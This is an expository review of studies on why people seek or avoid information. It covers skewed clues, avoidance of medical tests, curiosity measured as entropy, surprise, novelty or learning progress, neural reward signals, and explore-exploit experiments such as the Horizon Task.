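In their first experiment, an experimenter rolled a die in front of each group of participants and covered it with a cup before anyone could see the result. The roll gave each of the 700 participants an even chance of winning $10, but they were not shown the result until the end of the session, about 30 minutes later. Before then, a computer with the result offered each participant a choice between two kinds of clue. For example, a positively skewed clue might show a red ball to half the winners and a black ball to everybody else. A red ball proves a win, and a black ball lowers the chance of a win from a half to a third. The matching negatively skewed clue shows a black ball to half the losers and a red ball to everybody else, so black proves a loss and red raises the chance of a win to two thirds.

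The table gives the average feeling each option would produce for three people. The first two have the curves from the job example. The third feels 0 when sure of a loss, 0.50 at a one-third chance of winning, 0.55 at an even chance, 0.65 at two thirds and 1 when sure of a win. Her feelings change a lot when she becomes certain of either outcome, but only a little as the odds vary in between.

| Curve | No news | Full answer | Positively skewed clue | Negatively skewed clue |
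|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p^2$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $\sqrt{p}$ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Steep at both ends | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The person with the $p^2$ curve likes any news, and the person with the square-root curve prefers none. Only the third person refuses the full answer but accepts a clue, and only if the clue is positively skewed.

Masatlioglu and colleagues found such people. Given a choice between the full answer and no news, 30% chose no news, but only 13% did when the alternative was the positively skewed clue. If everybody's curve bent one way throughout, the two shares would be equal, because each person would always be better off with more news or always worse off. When the alternative was the negatively skewed clue, 28% chose no news, about the same share as refused the full answer. When people had to choose between the two skewed clues, 79% preferred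 the positive one.

The researchers also measured how much they would have to pay people to switch to the option they had turned down. On average, people valued the positively skewed clue at 24 cents more than no news, but the full answer at only 8 cents more. Even 24 cents is less than 5% of the lottery's average payout of $5.

A second experiment tracked 250 people across several choices. Of those who refused the full answer, 54 then chose between a positively skewed clue and an even-handed one that contained less information. If they simply disliked information, they should have picked the one with less, but only 44% did. In the University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?*, Orhun explains that people manage their emotions about the future by "choosing the beliefs they want to carry". Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information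 Preferences and Skewness"*, reran the analysis on the original data and reached the same conclusions, including with other statistical tests. This rules out errors in the calculations but does not test the findings on new participants.

Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, presented uncertainty either as a compound lottery, in which an early draw decides which lottery a person holds and a later draw decides the prize, or as a chance to get early information about the prize. People preferred later resolution when they faced the compound lottery and earlier resolution when they saw the choice as one about information, and they paid to get what they preferred in both cases. The formulas use only the probabilities a person holds at each moment, which can be the same under both descriptions, so no $\phi$ or $g$ can produce both preferences.

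Later experimenters tested whether the difference arises because the prize already exists in only one of the descriptions, and found that it doesn't. In another of their experiments, which had three possible prizes, people preferred early news under both descriptions. The effect of wording may therefore depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

The 2024 working paper *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* reports that most participants in its experiment chose to learn an uncertain amount of money bit by bit, but an uncertain probability all at once. The Kreps–Porteus model treats the two alike, so it doesn't explain the difference. The paper attributes it to "process utility", which depends on how people take in information as well as on what they learn from it.

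### People who would rather not know

Avoidance is the hardest case for theories of information seeking, because free information seems like it could only help. Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, propose that people estimate how much information would help them reach a goal (instrumental utility), how knowing would feel compared with not knowing (hedonic utility), and how much the information would strengthen their understanding of the world (cognitive utility). In their account, people combine these estimates and avoid the information if the result is negative.

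In *Would You Want to Know?*, Sharot and Sunstein describe two opposite choices about medical information. When Sunstein's father had a fatal brain tumour, Sunstein's mother told her husband that he was fine and told her son the truth. By their account, she judged that the news would make her husband miserable, that he could do nothing with it and that it would add little to his understanding. When Sharot was pregnant, her doctor offered a genetic test of the unborn child that might reveal risks without a clear prognosis. She accepted at once, with no idea what she would do with the results.

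Most surveys find that some people want to know and others don't. In *Get Ready for a Future With a Genetic Crystal Ball*, Sunstein surveyed about 400 Americans on what they would want to know. Of these, 58% wanted to know if they had a genetic predisposition to specific cancers, 47% wanted to know about Alzheimer's disease, and 27% wanted to know the year of their death. Sunstein suggests that many people ask themselves whether they could do anything about bad news, which could explain this order. But dread would produce the same order, and the survey can't be used to separate the two explanations.

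Some of the other answers are a reason to be cautious about hypothetical questions. Only 54% wanted to know how the stock market would be doing on a given future date, though knowing could have made them rich. Researchers at Washington University offered healthy volunteers aged 65 and over an estimate of their own risk of Alzheimer's dementia. According to Being Patient's *Do You Really Want to Know Your Risk of Getting Alzheimer’s?*, there were 274 volunteers, and the estimates were 82% to 84% accurate over five years. Neuroscience News' *Want to Know Your Alzheimer’s Risk?* reports that 81% had expressed interest beforehand, but only 60% accepted the offer. Those who declined mentioned anxiety, the burden on their families and the lack of effective treatment. People who volunteer for dementia research are probably keener than most to know, so the general public might refuse more often.

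Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, is a starker case. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can detect it years before symptoms appear. The result could inform decisions about children, savings and retirement, so it has instrumental value even without a cure. Yet Oster and colleagues (2013) found that few people at risk take the test.

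The square-root curve can account for this. At even odds, such a person feels 0.71 without the test and averages 0.5 with it, so they will refuse the test unless its practical benefit exceeds 0.21 on the same scale. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because they lose their hope by learning the result.

People also turn down good news. Scientific American describes a survey by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero of more than 2,000 people, in which over 60% didn't want to know what they were getting for Christmas and about 37% didn't want to know the sex of their unborn child. They probably enjoy the suspense, which a curve that bends downwards could represent. But some avoidance has nothing to do with waiting. In another study covered by Scientific American, about 45% of people would avoid finding out how much more they would have earned from a different investment fund. That outcome is in the past,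 so the news would only bring regret, which is also a belief-dependent reward but not an anticipatory one.

### Prediction or redescription

A theory that can explain both seeking and avoiding information risks explaining nothing. If a woman takes a test, we infer that her curve bends upwards, and if her brother refuses it, that his bends downwards, so neither choice could have counted against the theory. Sharot and Sunstein's framework is even less constrained, because it lets three quantities vary and doesn't specify how people weigh them.

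The account can be tested by whether one curve explains several choices by the same person. For example, someone who prefers more news to less at every level should never prefer a skewed clue to the full answer. In the second Michigan experiment, people's choices between positive and negative skew agreed across pairs of questions 65% to 79% of the time, which is more than chance but far from perfect. Nielsen's result is more damaging, because it suggests that a curve fitted under one description of a choice may fail under another.

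The skewness results are the best evidence that the account can predict avoidance. Several theorists, including Caplin and Eliaz in 2003, had suggested that positively skewed information would reduce avoidance, and Masatlioglu and colleagues later tested this and found support for it. But the prediction was about how to coax people who avoid news, and it did not identify who would avoid it.

To predict that, researchers would need to measure the feelings separately from the choices. Kobayashi and colleagues began by giving one group questionnaires on anxiety, depression and the enjoyment of future pleasures, among other traits. None of the scores was associated with how people looked for information about gains, and the associations for losses were only mild. This is disappointing for a theory about feelings, although a general questionnaire may be too imprecise to capture how someone feels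 about a prize of less than a dollar. Asking people how they expect to feel with and without a particular piece of news would be a fairer test.

### Facts that are neither good news nor bad

Anticipatory utility requires an outcome to look forward to or dread, and a trivia question usually has none. Someone who wonders which planet has the most moons doesn't hope for one answer over another, so $g$ has nothing to apply to and the theory assigns no value to learning the answer.

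A partial solution is that a person who has made a guess can hope to be right. With the $p^2$ curve, the value of checking a guess that has a chance $c$ of being right is $c-c^2$, which is highest when $c$ is one half. Van Lieshout and colleagues note that people in trivia experiments are also most curious at intermediate levels of uncertainty. Their simpler explanation is that the questions people know least about may be on subjects that don't interest them, which would also make curiosity fall when uncertainty is high.

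But pride in a good guess can't explain why people risked electric shocks to learn the secret of a magic trick. Many viewers have no guess, and the secret is neither good nor bad news for them. Sharot and Sunstein would count the secret under cognitive utility, because it improves a person's understanding of how the world works. People can want information for this reason whatever it turns out to contain, and regardless of how it feels to wait for an outcome.

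## Curiosity as a reward in itself

Many psychologists and computer scientists suppose that people want to know things like the secret of a magic trick because learning is rewarding in the way that food is. This intrinsic reward comes from learning, novelty or surprise itself, and requires no outside benefit or feelings about how things will turn out. Supporters of the idea disagree about what the reward is for, and their answers lead to different predictions.

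### What the reward might be for

The economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels like a deprivation, as hunger does, and the missing information relieves it. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, express a later version of this information-gap theory as a formula:

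$$C = w\cdot H(\pi)$$

Here $C$ is curiosity about a question, $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the person's beliefs about the answer, and $w$ is how much the question matters to them or holds their attention. A reader torn evenly between two suspects in a crime novel has one bit of uncertainty. So does someone asked whether the fortieth digit of pi is even, but probably only the reader cares enough to stay up late to find out.

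Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, consider the term "information gap" too vague to build into a machine. They define it using the philosopher Ilhan Inan's idea of a known unknown, a concept people put together from things they already understand. For example, someone who reads that dark fluid has splashed a white wall can wonder how the fluid got there because they know what fluids and walls are.

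They also separate what triggers curiosity from what satisfies it. A reader who finishes a good mystery doesn't reread it but buys another. This complicates the comparison with hunger, since people don't usually pay to be deprived. Loewenstein's supporters could reply that people happily work up an appetite when they expect a good dinner.

Others drop the weight $w$ and treat the reduction in entropy, also called information gain, as the reward. Every bit then counts equally, whatever it is about. Surprise is a different quantity, which depends on the probability $p(o)$ that the person had given to what they then observed:

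$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p(o)$$

Entropy is the average surprise over all possible results, so the two are easy to confuse, but the surprise of a single result can differ widely from the entropy. Someone with a 1% chance of winning a raffle has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty before the draw, while a win carries 6.6 bits of surprise.

Novelty depends on how rarely a person has encountered something. A simple measure is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of encounters so far. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complain that researchers often use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably. *Novelty is not surprise* points out that a person who seeks novelty will head for a place they have never visited even if they are certain of getting there, so arriving does not surprise them.

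Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people searching for money were drawn to novel places even when exploring them didn't help. The participants knew that a reward existed but not how to reach it, and novelty-seeking explained their exploration better than seeking surprise or uncertainty did. Uncertainty-seeking might still suit someone whose task was to draw an accurate map.

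The remaining candidate, learning progress, is how fast a person is improving:

$$LP = \text{recent accuracy} - \text{earlier accuracy}$$

The standard example is a "noisy TV" that switches at random between a black screen and a white one. However long someone watches, each new screen removes one bit of uncertainty about its colour and brings one bit of surprise. But the viewer never gets better at guessing the colour, so their learning progress is zero.

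The table compares the candidates on five cases. Any two of them disagree on at least one.

| Case | Gap | Entropy reduction | Surprise | Novelty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gripped reader learns which of two equally likely suspects did it | High | 1 bit | 1 bit | Low | None |
| A bored viewer sees the next screen of a noisy TV | Low | 1 bit | 1 bit | Low | None |
| A regular player wins a 1% raffle | Low | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | Low | None |
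| A visitor enters a new room that matches its plan exactly | None | None | None | High | None |
| A typist gets faster on a keyboard they know by heart | None | None | None | Low | High |

### One bit, early or late

Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of a prize and the result will appear in a minute whatever happens, but the player can pay to see it now. If they pay, they gain one bit now and nothing later. If they wait, they gain nothing now and one bit later. The total is one bit either way. The same is true if the news comes in pieces, because the gains add up to the difference between the uncertainty at the start and the uncertainty at the end:

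$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(H_{t-1}-H_t)=H_0-H_T$$

Here $H_0$ is the entropy at the start, and $H_t$ is the entropy remaining after step $t$. In the Melbourne card lottery, three black cards in a row from the informative set gave 0.10, 0.36 and 0.54 bits, which add up to 1. The five cards from the random set gave no information about the result, so the full bit came when the result appeared.

If entropy reduction is the reward and people don't discount it, they should be indifferent to free early news and unwilling to pay for it. This follows from potential-based shaping, in which adding rewards equal to changes in a score leaves the best course of action unchanged. People in Melbourne did pay for early news, contrary to this prediction.

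Surprise is an even worse explanation. If red and black were equally likely on every card, the five random cards carried five bits of surprise and the lottery result added a sixth. The informative cards also carried five bits, but the result then added none. Someone seeking surprise should therefore have preferred the random cards. Novelty and learning progress also give no reason to pay for the informative cards, because the cards in both sets were equally familiar and neither set made anyone better at predicting the next lottery.

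An explanation of why people pay for early news must include something that depends on time. People might discount information, so that a bit now is worth more than a bit later. If a bit is worth $v$ and loses 1% of its value with each second of delay, someone would pay up to 14% of $v$ to get it 15 seconds sooner. But this is an extremely steep rate. If people discounted information at 5% a year, as they might discount money, a 15-second delay would reduce its value by only a few parts in a hundred million.

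Alternatively, each moment of uncertainty might carry a penalty. Bennett and colleagues fitted a similar model, although their penalty applied per card. If the penalty is $c$ per bit per second, seeing the result $T$ seconds early avoids a penalty of $cT$ per bit. Anticipation would also make timing matter, because a pleasant or unpleasant wait has a duration.

Discounting and a cost for uncertainty are harder to tell apart than they seem. If a bit loses value by a factor $\gamma$ with each step and no uncertainty remains at the end, the total discounted reward is

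$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}(H_{t-1}-H_t)=\gamma H_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}H_t$$

The term $\gamma H_0$ does not depend on the person's choices. The rest is a penalty for each moment at which uncertainty remains. So a person who loves information and is impatient for it will make the same choices as one who dislikes uncertainty and discounts that dislike at the same rate.

Theories that equate curiosity with information gain therefore cannot explain why people pay for early news unless they add an assumption about time. They do better with experiments in which people who decline the information never get it, such as the one with the heated probe, where the choice is between one bit and none. The information-gap theory can explain both kinds of experiment if a gap in knowledge is unpleasant for as long as it stays open. But then people who buy early news are paying to spend less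 time wondering, since they would have got the information anyway.

### Trading information against money and juice

In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024), Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues measured how much people value information. They asked 565 people to choose between pairs of gambles. Each gamble showed four stacks of coins, and the computer would pick one stack at random as the payout. The gamble's colour indicated whether the person would learn which stack they had won, but this information could not affect the payout.

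When one gamble was informative and the other was not, people chose the informative one 69% of the time. On average, they would give up 1 cent, or 17% of a gamble's average payout, for the information. Four monkeys used eye movements to make similar choices for juice, and one gave up 16% of the average payout.

The experiment could also show whether people and monkeys value information according to how many bits it contains. A gamble that pays 0 or 10 cents at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 5 cents. A gamble that pays 0 cents a quarter of the time, 10 cents a quarter of the time and 5 cents otherwise has a higher entropy, 1.5 bits, but a lower standard deviation, about 3.5 cents. If the number of bits determined the value, information about the second kind of gamble should be worth more, but both species valued information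 about the first kind more.

This agrees with the pain experiment, in which people accepted heat more often when the two prizes differed more. The information-gap theory could include the money at stake in the weight $w$, but then entropy would explain less of what people do.

Much of what people paid for information had nothing to do with uncertainty. They paid 1.06 cents on average when the outcome was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was certain and there was nothing to find out. Even people who understood what the colours meant paid for information about certain outcomes. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted an extra visual cue or confirmation that the money would reach their account. Individually, only 12% of participants clearly valued information more as uncertainty increased.

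Three of the monkeys also did a version of the task in which a clock on each gamble showed when the informative cue would come and when the result would appear anyway. They valued the cue more when it came further ahead of the result, especially when the outcome was more uncertain. A penalty for each moment of uncertainty predicts this pattern, because an early cue avoids a penalty equal to the amount of uncertainty multiplied by the time it would have lasted. A separate group of 210 people also preferred early cues on average, but the preference was statistically clear in only 21% of them.

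Most of the people avoided risky gambles and most of the monkeys sought them, but both species valued information more when the gamble was riskier. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues conclude that information is an incentive in its own right, separate from attitudes to risk. This is good evidence against theories that explain information seeking and risk attitudes by a single mechanism. It doesn't rule out anticipatory feelings as the reason for seeking information, because a person's feelings during a wait need not match their taste for risk.

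### Choosing what to learn

Researchers can't use lotteries to test learning progress, because nobody gets better at predicting them. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) instead had 382 people guess which of two foods each cartoon monster liked, using four families of monsters. In the easiest family, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined their food. In the next, they varied in two features, but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on a combination of two features, and in the last family it was random.

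Participants tried each family 15 times and then played 250 more rounds with whichever families they chose. They received a dollar no matter how well they did. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

The people preparing for a test spent 37% of their rounds on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. Those without a goal spent 23% of their rounds there and 33% on the easiest family. Even so, 52 of the 186 people without a goal mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

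To explain these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value that combined the person's recent accuracy, $PC$, with their learning progress, $LP$:

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

$PC$ was the number of correct guesses in the last 15 tries at that family, and $LP$ was the change between the earlier and later parts of those 15 tries. The Boltzmann choice model used these values to predict choices. Even after a penalty for the extra parameter, the model with both terms fit better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people with a test and 74% of those without.

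Progress affects what people choose to practise, but this doesn't mean most people find it rewarding. The average weight on progress was 0.08 without a test and 0.06 with one, while the standard deviation between people was more than 0.6. Many people must therefore have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave a family when they were improving at it.

Of the people guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to whatever they got wrong. The second group spent more time on the random family. It's hard to say whether following progress led to more learning or the reverse, because someone who is working out the hard rule will register progress there and may stay for any number of reasons.

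Two other experiments give more direct support. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning faster there. When they left, they chose the next one partly by how much progress they expected to make and partly by its novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessing where characters were hiding preferred characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress.

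The right formula for learning progress is still in dispute. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that it should count the size of a change in performance, whatever its direction. If the rules of a game change and a player gets worse at it, the ordinary formula gives negative progress. It would then steer them to another activity just when they had something new to learn.

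### Why curiosity often peaks in the middle

People are often most curious about a trivia question when they are moderately confident of the answer, so curiosity plotted against knowledge forms an upside-down U. A review by Ten and colleagues covers seven theories that can account for this pattern.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that curiosity comes from conflict between competing responses and is proportional to their average strength multiplied by their entropy. When asked to name the hottest planet in the solar system, someone who knows nothing about planets has no strong candidates, and an expert has only Venus. Someone torn between Venus and Mercury has two, so they are the most curious. The information-gap formula works the same way if learning about a subject makes a question seem more important while leaving less of the answer to find out.

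Dubey and Griffiths started instead from what a rational learner with limited time should study. In their theory, it is worth learning more about something in proportion to the chance of meeting it again, multiplied by the confidence that another look would add. If confidence $c$ rises with diminishing returns, another look adds an amount proportional to $1-c$. If things that people have met often are also likelier to come up again, the chance of meeting one is proportional to $-\ln(1-c)$. Multiplying the two gives

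$$\text{value of learning more}\;\propto\;-(1-c)\ln(1-c)$$

which is highest when confidence is about 63%. But if everything is equally likely to come up again, only the $1-c$ remains, and people should be most curious about what they know least.

The U is therefore a by-product of learning efficiently under certain conditions, and Ten and colleagues say we should not expect it everywhere. Someone who sought middling confidence for its own sake would do badly, because they could watch the noisy TV forever and guess right half the time.

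All seven theories can produce the U, so finding it in an experiment doesn't favour any of them. Ten and colleagues think the theories are compatible and all describe ways to maximise knowledge, though they acknowledge that this is partly speculation. People remember the answers to trivia questions better when they were curious about them, which offers some support, but this is far from showing that curiosity directs people to what is most worth knowing.

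### Feeling curious and going to look

If curiosity is the anticipation of a reward, then it should weaken when the reward is harder to get, because people value money and food less when they have to wait or work for them. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 419 people. (Researchers who preregister an experiment publish their plan for it before collecting the data.)

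In the first experiment, 82 students rated their curiosity about 40 trivia questions. They knew that each answer would take either 15 or 60 key presses, about 3 or 12 seconds of work. Their average ratings were 3.53 out of 7 for answers that took 15 presses and 3.56 for those that took 60. A statistical comparison favoured no effect of effort by a factor of 133.

In the second, people revealed the first letter of the answer before they rated their curiosity, so they had already felt how much work it took. The result was less clear. When people had to complete every question, their curiosity ratings were 4.36 for low effort and 4.20 for high effort. The difference seemed to come from people who were already sure of the answer, and it disappeared when Liquin left out those responses.

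Effort did affect whether people continued with an answer. When they could skip the rest, they continued on 4.9 of 10 easy questions and 4.1 of 10 hard ones. Curiosity made a much bigger difference. People continued 5% of the time when they gave a question the lowest curiosity rating and 83% when they gave it the highest.

In the third experiment, people saw the answer only if they found a hidden word in a grid of letters within nine seconds. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they attempted but only 42% of the hard ones. When people had to attempt every puzzle, effort again made almost no difference to curiosity, with ratings of 4.18 and 4.17. People who could skip a puzzle attempted fewer of the hard ones.

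This is a problem for the idea that curiosity tracks how much a person is actually about to learn, because a hard puzzle more than halved their chance of learning anything. Liquin suggests that people instead imagine how much they would learn if they got the answer. The question may have encouraged this, since someone asked how curious they are about an answer may well ignore the key presses.

The tasks were also short, and the effort was unrelated to the subject. In a chemistry course, hard work is a sign that learning will be slow, which might well affect curiosity. But the results show that a decision to look something up reflects both curiosity and the effort required, so someone who declines to search may be just as curious as someone who does.

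### What a reward signal in the brain shows

Brain regions that respond to food and money also respond to information, but this does not necessarily make information a reward like any other. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* points out that in many experiments, choosing an option brings both a payoff and knowledge about that option, so the two signals would overlap even if the brain processed them separately.

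Bromberg-Martin and colleagues varied information and juice independently. They recorded 375 neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, of two monkeys. Many of these neurons fired less when an offer was better, and their firing combined the amount of juice, the delay and the information into something close to a single value. In the pallidum, an area that sends signals to the habenula, many neurons responded to only some of these features.

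When a habenula neuron responded to an offer as if it were worse than usual, the monkey was less likely to choose it. The researchers then passed a weak current through the habenula while the monkey looked at the second of two offers. Both monkeys chose that offer less often, as if it contained 0.164 ml less juice for one and 0.036 ml less for the other. Current during the first offer had no reliable effect. The current may also have excited nerve fibres passing through the habenula, so the habenula's own neurons may not be responsible for the whole effect.

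This is strong evidence that information and juice influence choice through a shared signal, but it is not evidence that the monkeys, or people, would value the information on reflection. The researchers calculated each offer's value from the animals' own choices, so a neuron that tracks this value is tracking what the animal tends to choose. A smoker who wishes he could stop still smokes, and we would expect a signal of this kind to register the cigarette as valuable to him.

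A response to one kind of news also does not show that people want news in general. Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, in *A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards*, found that attitudes to information about rewards and about punishments were separate, both in behaviour and in neural activity. An animal that wants to know early whether juice is coming may not want to know early about something unpleasant.

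## Exploring now in order to choose better later

Most of the information in the experiments so far was useless to the people who wanted it. But when information can improve a later choice, even someone who cares only about payoffs has a reason to explore. A diner who can either return to a restaurant they know is good (exploit) or try one that might be better (explore) faces what psychologists call an explore-exploit dilemma.

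### Two machines and a limited number of plays

Suppose a player has a limited number of plays to divide between two machines. One machine pays 0.6 every time. The other is equally likely to pay 1 every time or nothing every time, and the only way to find out which is to play it.

With one play left, trying the unknown machine averages 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the known machine pays. With two plays left, a player who tries it first still averages 0.5 on that play, but learns what it pays. Half the time they play it again for 1, and half the time they go back to the known machine for 0.6, so the second play averages 0.8. The total is 1.3, against 1.2 for staying with the known machine. With six plays left, each of the five later plays averages 0.8, so trying the unknown machine first averages 4.5 in total, against 3.6 for staying with the known one.

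Trying the unknown machine therefore costs 0.1 once and gains 0.2 on every later play. The 0.2 comes from an even chance of improving a payoff by 0.4. It is also what the formula for the value of information gives, since choosing after learning is worth 0.8 and choosing before is worth 0.6. With $n$ plays left, the net gain is

$$0.2\,(n-1)-0.1$$

This is negative when $n$ is 1 and positive when $n$ is 2 or more. Each play the player delays loses 0.2, so a player who is going to try the machine should do so immediately.

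The same reasoning covers other machines. If the known machine pays $s$, and the unknown one pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, trying it gains

$$(n-1)\,p\,(1-s)-(s-p)$$

With $s=0.6$ and $p=0.1$, the trial loses 0.5 and gains only 0.04 on each later play, so it is worth making only if at least 14 plays remain.

This calculation doesn't require the player to like finding things out. But someone who watched only the first play would see the player give up 0.1 for an unfamiliar option, as a merely curious player would.

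### Planning through one's own learning

The example is easy because one play reveals everything about the unknown machine. Suppose instead that it pays 1 on some plays and nothing on others, and that its chance of paying could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. A win raises the player's estimate of that chance from 50% to 67%, and a loss lowers it to 33%, but either way the player is still uncertain.

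To find out what the first play is worth, the player has to imagine each result, work out what they would then believe and do, and repeat this for every later play. They then average backwards from the last play. With two plays left, trying the machine is worth 1.13, against 1.2 for the known machine. With three plays left it is worth 1.78 against 1.8, and with four it is worth 2.43 against 2.4. Exploring therefore becomes the better choice with four plays left instead of two, because the player learns less from each play.

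This kind of planning quickly becomes too hard to do exactly. Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information in the human brain*, used a game with three decks of cards, each of which could give any whole number of points from 1 to 100. Each step has 300 combinations of choice and result, and six steps have about 730 trillion. To estimate the best choices, the researchers grouped the point values into ten levels and ignored any branch with a probability below one in a thousand. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes the best solution to the explore-exploit dilemma as too hard to compute in most cases.

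An information bonus is an amount added to an option's estimated value because little is known about it. In the two-machine game, we can find the right bonus by raising the known machine's payoff until the player no longer cares which machine to try. With $n$ plays left, this happens at a payoff of $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one play, 0.67 for two and 0.86 for six. The unknown machine's average stays at 0.5, so the bonuses are 0, 0.17 and 0.36. A player who adds the right bonus and picks the higher total will choose correctly without working through the later plays.

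The mathematician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that an exact score of this kind exists for a large family of problems in which the player can go on indefinitely and discounts later payoffs at a steady rate. But computing the exact score can be laborious, and many practical rules use a cruder one. The upper confidence bound rule, for instance, gives option $a$ the score

$$\bar{r}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

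Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the option's average payoff so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has tried it, $t$ is the total number of plays across all options, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. An option tried once gets twice the bonus of an option tried four times.

This rule is easy to follow because it needs only a record of the past. It doesn't depend on how many plays remain, so someone who follows it may try the unknown machine on their last play and lose 0.1, with no plays left to use what they learn. If people had evolved such a shortcut, it could look very much like curiosity. Another simple approach is to choose somewhat at random, ideally with more randomness when there is more uncertainty.

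### One choice left, or six

It is difficult to test whether people explore for the sake of later choices. In most games used to study this, players keep choosing the option that pays well, so they soon know most about the best option. Payoff and knowledge are then correlated, which makes it hard to tell which one affects the next choice. Perhaps for this reason, earlier studies disagreed about whether people seek out less-known options at all.

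Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, avoided this problem with a game called the Horizon Task. Students at Princeton played 320 short games with pairs of slot machines. Each payoff was between 1 and 100 points and typically fell about 8 points from the machine's average. The two machines' averages differed by 4 to 30 points and did not change during a game.

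For the first four plays of each game, the computer told students which machine to use. In half the games they played each machine twice, and in the other half they played one machine once and the other three times. They then had either one free choice or six, and the screen showed which from the start of the game. The researchers analysed only the first free choice, since until then they had controlled how much the students knew about each machine.

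To measure exploration, they fitted a version of the Boltzmann choice model. Leaving out a term for any preference between left and right, the chance of picking the less-known machine is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta R+A)/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta R$ is its average payoff so far minus the other machine's. $A$ is the information bonus, in points, and $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices, so $1/\sigma$ does the job of $\beta$.

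With six choices ahead, students picked the less-known machine half the time when it had averaged 8 points less than the other, so the bonus was about 8 points. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger bonus with six choices ahead than with one, and 28 chose more randomly. Wilson and colleagues conclude that people explore in two ways, by aiming for the less-known option (directed exploration) and by varying their choices more (random exploration).

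The students did not explore as an ideal planner would. When the researchers simulated one, its bonus also grew with the number of choices ahead, but the students' bonus appeared to be too large. The ideal planner also chooses without any randomness. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may use randomness to limit the damage from setting the bonus wrongly. That seems possible, but people may also think less hard about a choice when they have five more to come, which would look the same in the data.

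### What people might want from the last play

When a person has only one choice left, the information it gives has no instrumental value because there is no later choice to improve. Any attraction to the less-known machine on that play must therefore come from something else. If that attraction is just as strong with six choices ahead, subtracting the one-choice bonus from the six-choice bonus leaves only the part that comes from exploring for later use. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug study that used the Horizon Task, explains the single-choice games this way, as a baseline for how much each person tends to approach or avoid the unknown.

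A player who tries the unknown machine on the last play might be curious, meaning they have a terminal preference for knowing. But they might also enjoy gambling between 0 and 1, expect unfamiliar machines to be generous, be following a habit that makes sense when more plays remain, or have pressed the wrong button.

Other motives push people the opposite way. Many people dislike options whose odds they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Three of the Horizon Task researchers ran a related experiment in which 30 students chose between two wheels of fortune. The slices showed the points each wheel could award, but question marks covered four slices on one wheel. Students with one spin chose the wheel with hidden slices 38% of the time, while students with five spins chose it 56% of the time on their first spin. The number of spins made no such difference in a version where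 every slice was visible.

The baseline measures only the net effect of curiosity and aversion to ambiguity, so a person who picks the less-known option half the time on the last play may have neither tendency, or may have both in equal strength.

Even a clear preference on the last play may have little to do with liking or disliking the unknown. In a later version of the Horizon Task, 34 people played some games to win points and others to avoid losing them. They chose the less-known machine more often in the loss games, whether they had one choice left or six. Having six choices instead of one made them choose that machine more often, by about the same amount in both kinds of game, so exploring for later use did not seem to depend on whether they faced gains or losses.

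The researchers attribute the difference to what people expected before they played. Suppose someone expects a typical machine to pay about 50 points. One machine has paid 70 on its only play, and another has averaged 70 over three plays. A single high payoff could easily be luck, so a sensible estimate for the first machine is closer to 50 than the estimate for the second. This person will choose the better-known machine even if they neither like nor dislike uncertainty. If both machines have averaged 30, the same reasoning favours the less-known one. People did choose the less-known machine more when both were paying badly, although in the simplest analysis the pattern was weak in the games with gains.

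The subtraction also depends on the other attractions being equally strong in short and long games, which may be wrong. Giving up 8 points may seem like a lot when there is only one payoff and very little when five more will follow. A person who is equally curious in both might then act on that curiosity more in the longer games, and the subtraction would count the difference as exploration for later use.

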